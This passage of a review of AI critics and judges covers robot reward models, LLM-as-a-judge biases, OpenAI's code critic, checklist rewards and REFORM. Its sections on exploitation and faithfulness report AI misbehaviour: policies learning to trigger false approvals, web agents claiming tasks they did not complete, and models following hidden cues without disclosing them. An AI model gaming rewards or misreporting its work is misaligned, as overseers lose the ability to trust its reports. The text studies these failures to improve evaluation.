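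Huang and colleagues explain this by treating the added reward as an estimate of what the agent can still earn. If the estimate is too low, the agent has less guidance but isn't drawn to a bad state. If it is too high, the agent may head for a state from which it has to redo part of the task. They show that only overestimates can raise the theoretical upper limit on how far the policy falls short of the best one. A higher limit makes slow learning possible but doesn't prove that it happens.

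The experiment also compared unequal numbers of errors. If a map has 500 locations and 10 subgoals, false rewards at 10% of locations add 50 errors, while removing 10% of the subgoal rewards adds one. Robot training often has a similar imbalance, though, because failures outnumber successes early on. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their games had very sparse rewards and long tasks, which may exaggerate the harm from false positives.

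In a navigation game, agents scored lower when researchers added rewards from learned models that compared the agents' behaviour with written instructions. They scored 24.9 with the game's own reward alone, and 19.4 or 12.4 with added rewards from one of two such models.

Both false positives and overlooked progress can spoil a robot's training. False positives did so with TOPReward's scores in Memmel and colleagues' fruit task and with RoboReward's in Robometer's tests. With SOLE-R1, most of the unsuccessful policies failed because the critic overlooked their progress. A critic like RoboFAC-7B, which rejects nearly every success, would produce almost no false positives but would still be useless for training.

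These robot studies compared whole reward models, so they don't isolate the effect of each type of error. False positives look more dangerous when a policy trains on the reward for a long time, because the policy can learn to produce them. If the critic only ranks finished attempts, it needs to put them in the right order. Liang and colleagues conclude that the best current evaluators do this well enough for selecting and filtering data.

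### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A false explanation can lead to a false verdict. In one FailBench recording, a robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, which stayed empty. Gemma's written reasoning described the apple as clearly inside the bowl, and its verdict was "success". In another recording, the gripper appeared to be holding some grapes from one camera angle, but two other views showed them on the table. The model's reasoning relied on the misleading view. Longer reasoning didn't prevent such mistakes. Gemma's reasoning averaged 1,868 characters when its answer was wrong and 1,464 when it was right, perhaps because the model writes more about difficult cases.

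A critic can also give a correct verdict with a false explanation, and a benchmark that scores only the verdict won't detect the error. In the AgentRoboCritic test, GPT-6 Astra recognised 245 failures but named a different fault from the human annotators in 32 of them. If a robot learns only from the verdict, these 32 errors make no difference, because the reward is 0 either way. They matter if the robot acts on the explanation, for example when a critic correctly reports that the robot missed a cup but says it missed on the wrong side.

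Explanations are harder to check than verdicts because the true cause of a real failure may be unknown. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) avoids this problem by creating failures with known causes and recording camera images and force measurements. The researchers train a simple classifier to predict the cause from each kind of data. If the classifier succeeds, the data must contain some information about the cause, unless the classifier has found a shortcut.

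Two tests check whether a classifier relies on shortcuts. One scrambles the labels, which should reduce accuracy to chance, and the other changes the camera angle. In one group of tasks, a classifier with near-perfect accuracy failed when the angle was new because it had learned to recognise the scene instead of the failure. A VLM fine-tuned on recordings from one fixed camera could have the same weakness and still write convincing explanations.

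An imperfect critic can still help a planner in conditions like those the critic trained on. On their project page, Pacaud and colleagues report that Guardian's feedback raised a robot's success rate on ten new simulated tasks from 0.45 to 0.54. The comparison robot had no critic, so the gain could come from the explanations or just from knowing when to try again. Guardian had also trained on failures from the same simulator. If Guardian mistakes two thirds of failures for successes elsewhere, as the FailBench estimate suggests, the planner would often not learn that anything had gone wrong.

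### Training critics on failures

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, attribute many false positives to a shortage of recorded failures. They compared three reward models with people's rankings of real robot attempts. For picking up and placing objects, the models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs the same way people did. For tool use, the figure was only 52% to 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. In one video, a robot that was supposed to lift a lid without touching a bowl knocked into the bowl. All three models still gave the attempt high rewards because the lid was moving towards its destination.

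Robot datasets contain few failures because most policies learn by imitating successes, and researchers often discard the rest. A survey of robot data, *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), recommends keeping failures and recording when each one began, what caused it and whether the robot recovered, rather than only attaching a simple label.

Tian and colleagues tested whether examples would help GVL. In one version they added descriptions of common failures to its prompt, and in another they added both the descriptions and videos of real failures. With the videos, GVL's rewards agreed better with people's preferences and included fewer serious false positives than with descriptions alone. So the videos showed something useful that the written descriptions left out. But the descriptions came from people's comments on the same tasks, and an engineer may have no such comments for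 a new task.

FailBench suggests that the kind of failure in the training data matters more than the number. All five specialised models had trained on failures, yet none gained from it on average across other sources. RoboReward's developers made many of its training failures by changing the instructions paired with successful videos, and the model recognised none of REFLECT's 30 failures. In simulation, the Columbia critic learned from failures of the policy it would later judge. Where collecting such failures isn't feasible, its developers suggest having people demonstrate failures, which they say is quick and easy.

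A policy's failures change as it learns, so a critic trained on earlier failures can become outdated, as can the language-agent critics in the previous section. *FIERCE* (2026) notes that a failure score may not stay calibrated after a policy update and that researchers have to test this separately. The paper's training procedure updates the critic as the robot collects new attempts.

### Rewarding only confident judgements

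A stricter critic can reduce false positives without new data. In the example with 1,000 attempts, suppose a higher threshold makes the critic accept 50% of successes and 2% of failures. It then approves 50 successes and 18 failures, so 74% of its approvals are correct instead of 31%. The robot loses 30 successes it could have learned from, but avoids 162 false positives.

*RARM* (2026) applies this idea to progress rewards. Its reward model compares the robot's attempt with one recorded success, estimates how much of the recording the robot has matched, and rewards forward progress only when confidence in the estimate is high. Robots trained this way did better than robots trained on VLM-based or plain similarity rewards, both in simulation and in the real world, and an ablation supported the confidence rule. The method needs no examples of failure, but it assumes that the recording is representative,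 so a robot that finds a different solution might receive little reward.

Huang and colleagues tried a related rule for each instruction:

r = max(b − q, 0).

Here b is 1 if the match between behaviour and instruction passes a strict threshold, and 0 otherwise. The agent can earn the reward only once. The term q is the fraction of moments at which the previous version of the policy passed the threshold. If q is 0.9, the reward shrinks to 0.1, on the assumption that such frequent approval is probably false.

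With one of the two reward models, the subtraction raised the score in the navigation game from 12.4 to 37.5 but lowered the score in Crafter, a survival game, from 9.4 to 8.0. It does not distinguish a common trick from a skill that the agent has mastered.

Thresholds don't remove confident errors, such as Gemma's reasoning that the apple was in the bowl when the bowl was empty. Better images may prevent some of them. Navasardyan and colleagues had Gemini mark the part of the scene that would show the outcome, then cropped the images to that area before asking for a verdict. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong, and balanced accuracy on assembly was only 0.59 with cropping.

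### Checking approvals against real outcomes

If an engineer knows a critic's error rates, the true success rate can be estimated from its approvals:

p = (a − f) / (s − f),

where a is the share of attempts approved. In the original example, an approval rate of 26% gives (0.26 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 10%, which is correct. But if the policy has begun to repeat the trick, the approval rate after one round is 94%, and the formula gives an impossible 123%. The critic now accepts every failure instead of a fifth of them, so the old error rates no longer apply. In a milder case, the result would simply be too high, without any sign of a problem.

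Someone therefore has to keep comparing a sample of the critic's approvals with what happened. After the first round of the repeated trick, a person who checked 50 approved attempts could expect to find only about 13 real successes. Checking a sample takes far less work than labelling every attempt. Full labelling can still be worth the effort, since the robot in RoboReward's tests did better with a person's rewards than with the model's.

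Other sensors might settle some cases that cameras can't. Four of FailBench's sources, including the difficult assembly tasks, contain force or sound recordings, but the 13 models received only images and instructions. The benchmark therefore can't show how many of the missed contact failures a force sensor would have caught.

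## Language models as judges of behaviour in general

Checking a robot critic against real outcomes is slow because someone has to run the robot and look at the result. Judgements of text are much quicker to check. Since 2023, researchers have tested large language models (LLMs) as judges of chat answers, computer code and the records of software agents. Using a model this way is called LLM-as-a-judge. Some of the weaknesses they found also affect robot critics.

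### How a judge reaches a verdict

An engineer gives the judge the user's request, a scoring guide and one or two answers. The judge either scores a single answer, such as 7 out of 10, or picks the better of two. Comparisons are better at revealing small differences, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 15 for six systems to 4,950 for 100. If a question has a known solution, the engineer can add it as a reference.

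*TrustJudge* (2025) contains a typical prompt for comparing two answers. The judge is told to write a short explanation and then a verdict of A, B or tie, and to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names.

When a language model judges behaviour, its explanation can change the verdict only if it comes first, because the model writes one token at a time and each token depends on the earlier ones. An explanation written after the verdict can only justify it.

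### MT-Bench and the first list of biases

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared language-model judges with people on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. Six chatbots answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, voted on pairs of answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. Agreement between GPT-4 and people ranged from about 70% when the two chatbots were of similar quality to nearly 100% when one was much better.

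The study also tested three biases:

- **Position.** Zheng and colleagues showed each judge two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. A common remedy is to count a win only if the same answer wins in both orders.
- **Length.** They padded 23 answers by adding a reworded copy of a list that the answer already contained. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred 21 of the padded answers to the originals, and GPT-4 preferred two.
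- **Own outputs.** GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself, and Zheng and colleagues had too little data to say whether the bias was real.

These models are now more than three years old, so the figures are a poor guide to how current judges behave.

### Working out what an agent did

A judge of chat answers can read the whole answer. A judge of an agent has to establish what the agent did and whether it worked. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, tested this on 1,302 attempts by four language models to carry out tasks on websites, such as shopping or updating a work schedule. Experts labelled each attempt. On a subset that two experts labelled, they agreed about success 89.3% of the time. The table shows three of the 12 judges, along with the fixed rules that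 the original benchmarks use:

| Judge | Share of approvals that were correct | Share of successes approved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with the final page as text | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, with the final page as text | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| Fixed rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |

For every judge, at least 30% of approvals were wrong. But the fixed rules rejected nearly half of the successful attempts. One rule rejected a correct answer about a national park because the agent wrote a full sentence instead of only the park's name. This is a good argument for language models as judges, since they can recognise a success that the rule's author didn't foresee.

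The judges often accepted the agent's own account of events. In one task, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened a product from the first row but wrote that it was the right one, and the judge agreed. Another agent put cereal in a shopping cart without buying it, and the judge wrote that the agent had bought it.

An ablation suggests that the judges made little use of better evidence. When GPT-4o mini saw only the agent's actions and reasoning, 60.7% of its approvals were correct. Adding a screenshot of the final page raised this to 64.5%, but adding both the screenshot and a text version of the page raised it only to 62.1%. The judge was poor at noticing unnecessary actions that might cause harm, such as buying extra products, and only about 7% of its warnings were correct.

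Developers report better agreement with people for judges from 2026, but mostly from small checks of their own systems. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a judge of phone agents agreed with people on 95.7% of individual criteria across 100 trajectories, each labelled by one person. *ParaAgent* (2026) trains an agent on a judge's verdicts, which matched human labels 89% of the time for quality, 83% for faithfulness and 81% for usefulness.

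A broader comparison, *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), tested six judging methods with five language models on 931 trajectories. No method was consistently best. Misjudging even 10% to 15% of trajectories could substantially change the ranking of agents. Judges that did better on the benchmark also produced better agents when their verdicts were used as rewards.

A judge can depend less on the agent's account if it has a record that the agent didn't write. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) gives the judge a list of the changes the agent made to a database, similar to RoboThink's table of commanded and measured motions. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) instead has the judge quote its evidence, and a program accepts the score only if the quotes appear in the trajectory. This check catches invented quotes, but the judge can still misinterpret a real one.

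### Do written reasons make a judge more accurate?

Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers to ten maths questions, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 cases, but in only 6 when it had to solve the problem itself before judging. It made 3 errors when it solved the problem in a separate step, without seeing the answers, and then used its solution as a reference. Solving the problem first therefore helped, and doing so without seeing the answers helped more. D&A's separate description of a robot video relies on the same idea.

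Stronger judges seem to gain less from writing reasons. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared verdicts with and without a written explanation. On difficult comparisons, weaker judges became much less consistent without one, while the strongest held steady or improved. But a judge can be consistent without being accurate, for example by always choosing the longer answer. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) measured accuracy by running the same models with reasoning on and off. Larger models had less room to improve because they were already more accurate without reasoning.

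Reasons can also make a judge less accurate if they come from the model under judgement. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) tested judges on factual answers from DeepSeek-v3.1, of which only 35.6% were correct. The judges saw either the answer alone or the answer with the reasoning behind it:

| Judge | Accepted, answer alone | Accepted, with reasoning | Correct verdicts, answer alone | Correct verdicts, with reasoning |
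|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.8% | 93.6% | 54.6% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.2% | 93.4% | 42.6% | 41.4% |
| Llama3-70B | 73.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% | 47.2% |

When shown the reasoning, Qwen3-8B accepted about 91% of the wrong answers, compared with 57% without it. Rejecting every answer would have been correct 64.4% of the time, more often than any judge in the table. These are fairly small open models, and stronger ones may be harder to mislead. But a long argument can make a wrong answer more convincing to a judge, much as the web agents' false accounts did.

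### Do the reasons match what drove the verdict?

A judge's reasons are faithful if they reflect what led to the verdict. A judge might pick an answer because it is long but give clarity as the reason. Researchers often test faithfulness by planting a cue, such as a hint at the answer, and checking whether models that follow the cue mention it. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reviews these tests. Models often followed hidden cues without mentioning them, and newer reasoning models also rarely disclosed them. Most of this evidence comes from models answering questions, not from judges.

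These tests may exaggerate the problem. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention the hint. Judges also make mistakes when detecting these mentions. The paper's main judge agreed with people in 80% of cases, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. A judge based on GPT-4o agreed with people in 87% of cases, and 80% of the mentions it reported were real.

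*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) summarised an LLM judge's behaviour as a set of rules. Users rated the rules as significantly more useful than a baseline, but their understanding of the judge improved only marginally.

Reasons can also change people's minds. When participants in the MT-Bench study disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them its judgement. The participants considered it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4 can help people judge better, but most of the questions had no correct answer to check the new votes against. The second round of labelling in AgentRoboCritic has a similar weakness.

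### OpenAI's code critic

OpenAI's CriticGPT, which critiques computer code, is unrelated to the robot critic of the same name. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family to comment on code that ChatGPT had written. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs, describe them and then rate several critiques of the altered code. They trained a reward model to predict these ratings, then used PPO to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

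Raters preferred a language model critic's comments to a person's in 63% of comparisons on code with naturally occurring errors. The critic also caught more of the inserted bugs than the programmers did. But it reported more nonexistent problems too, because a critic that makes more claims is more likely to report both real bugs and false ones.

McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off by generating 28 critiques for each piece of code and choosing the one with the highest value of

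reward model score + λ × number of comments.

Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.0, another with five comments scores 0.4, and each comment adds λ to the total. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the shorter critique wins. If λ is 0.3, they are 1.6 and 1.9, so the longer one wins. The researchers didn't know which value of λ would produce the best training data for ChatGPT, because testing each one would have been too expensive.

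Programmers who started from the critic's comments found more problems than programmers working alone, and reported fewer nonexistent ones than the critic alone. They often deleted comments they disagreed with. A robot policy that follows every correction, such as RoboThink's, can't reject comments this way.

In another test, the critic reviewed ChatGPT answers that one person had rated flawless, most of which weren't code. When it reported a problem, a second person agreed that the problem was serious in 24% of cases. Without a critique, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of these answers. The critic was good at finding answers worth checking, although its comments may have influenced the reviewers. It would have been much less useful as an automatic penalty, because about three quarters of its reports were wrong or concerned something minor.

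### Scale, shared errors and exploitation

The main advantages of a language-model judge over a human one are speed and cost. McAleese and colleagues' programmers took a median of 50 minutes to review each example, which would be impractical for the thousands of attempts in a training run. Written reasons also give a person something specific to check, such as a line of code or a quoted action.

A second judge is a limited safeguard because both judges may make the same mistake, and their agreement would not reveal it. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, two judges scored 2,070 trajectories. Their average scores for each system were closely correlated (0.95 to 0.99), though one judge could give higher scores than the other. This correlation supports using judges to rank systems.

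A judge may also share errors with the model it judges. *LLaVA-Critic-R1* (2025) trained a VLM on 40,000 examples of judging, and the model also became better at answering visual questions. If judging and answering use many of the same abilities, a model may overlook the kinds of mistake it tends to make.

The web-agent results show no clear sign that language models favour their own work when judging. On WebArena, one of the benchmarks, GPT-4o put its own success rate at 50.0% and Qwen2.5-VL's at 52.6%, while experts put them at 42.3% and 33.3%. GPT-4o therefore overrated its competitor by 19.3 percentage points and itself by 7.7, reversing the experts' ranking.

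Using a judge's score as a reward risks reward hacking, and the MT-Bench study suggests how easily such a score can rise. Fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 conversations raised GPT-4's average rating of its answers from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, while its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. Some of the gain was real, since the original model hadn't learned to hold a conversation. But much of the rating clearly depended on style, and reinforcement learning would favour any change in style that raises it.

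### Scoring against a checklist

One way to make a judge's score less dependent on general impressions is to give it explicit criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write a separate checklist for every question, usually from a reference answer. The judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j,

where c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise. The weight w_j is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a known mistake.

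A weighted checklist can give substantial credit to a dangerous answer. In one example, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units (milliequivalents), but the reference answer is to start with about 150 because rapid correction is risky. The seven weights on the checklist add up to 5.3. An answer that recommended all 780 units could still earn 1.0 for the formula and 0.7 for using the patient's data correctly, for a reward of 1.7/5.3 = 0.32.

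In a second version, the judge reads the whole checklist and gives one overall rating from 1 to 10. This version did better overall. Gunjal and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions, and tested the result on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by doctors:

| What the judge received with the question and answer | HealthBench score |
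|---|---|
| Nothing else | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Checklist written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Checklist written by people | 34.8% |
| Checklist written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge the reference answer directly produced most of the 12-point gain. Turning that answer into a checklist added about 4 points. The paper describes even its weakest checklist as significantly better than the reference answer, but the difference is 0.3 points. In a separate ablation, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%.

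In the main experiments, the checklist method beat direct ratings by up to a relative 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. GPT-4o mini both supplied the rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so part of the larger gain may reflect the kind of answer that model tends to score highly. The science test has an answer key, so its smaller gain is more trustworthy. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes later work in which checklists and answer keys worked better together than either alone.

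### Training a reward model on its own mistakes

REFORM searches for a reward model's errors before a policy can exploit them. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) applied it to numeric reward models trained on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected.

To find bad responses with high scores, they first train a language model to write the kind of response that people rejected. At each step, it proposes its five most likely next tokens, and REFORM chooses the one with the highest value of

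r + α log π,

where r is the reward model's score for the text so far, π is the token's probability and α controls how natural the text must remain. The result should still be a bad response, but one that the reward model overrates. In one example, a response full of misspellings scored 6.03, compared with 3.38 for the response marked as preferred. REFORM finds good responses with low scores in a similar way, using a model trained on preferred responses.

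Pathmanathan and Huang did this for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranked correctly with the most confidence. They kept variants that reversed the ranking, gave them the correct labels and retrained the model from scratch. One dataset grew from 42,537 pairs to 46,790. On average, the new model was more robust to changes such as padding, repetition and misspellings, though not to added capital letters. The paper shows the size of these gains only in a chart.

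Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. The researchers had to retrain the model from scratch, because when they fine-tuned the existing model on the new examples alone, accuracy on the second dataset fell to 51.5%, close to guessing.

REFORM can't find every error, and Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim that it does. It searches once, before the policy starts training, so training may later expose different errors. It also depends on the altered responses staying good or bad as intended.

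### What has been tested on robots

In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) studied judges of web agents, computer agents and a simulated robot policy. They found that the judges approved too much behaviour, a tendency they call agreement bias, and that extra computation during judging didn't remove it. To reduce this bias, they had the judge describe the desired behaviour from partial information before evaluating the full attempt, which raised failure detection by 25 percentage points and accuracy by 14. The robot policy completed more tasks when the judge supervised it as it worked.

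VLMs that judge robot video can also favour later frames, rely on a false log line or approve too many failures. D&A's ablation showed that explicit criteria can help here too.

OpenAI's code critic, Rubrics as Rewards and REFORM have been tested only on text and code. Applying REFORM to a robot critic would be harder, because it would require realistic videos of failures that the critic mistakes for successes. Changing a few words can produce a new text response, but a realistic video has to show physically possible motion and contact.
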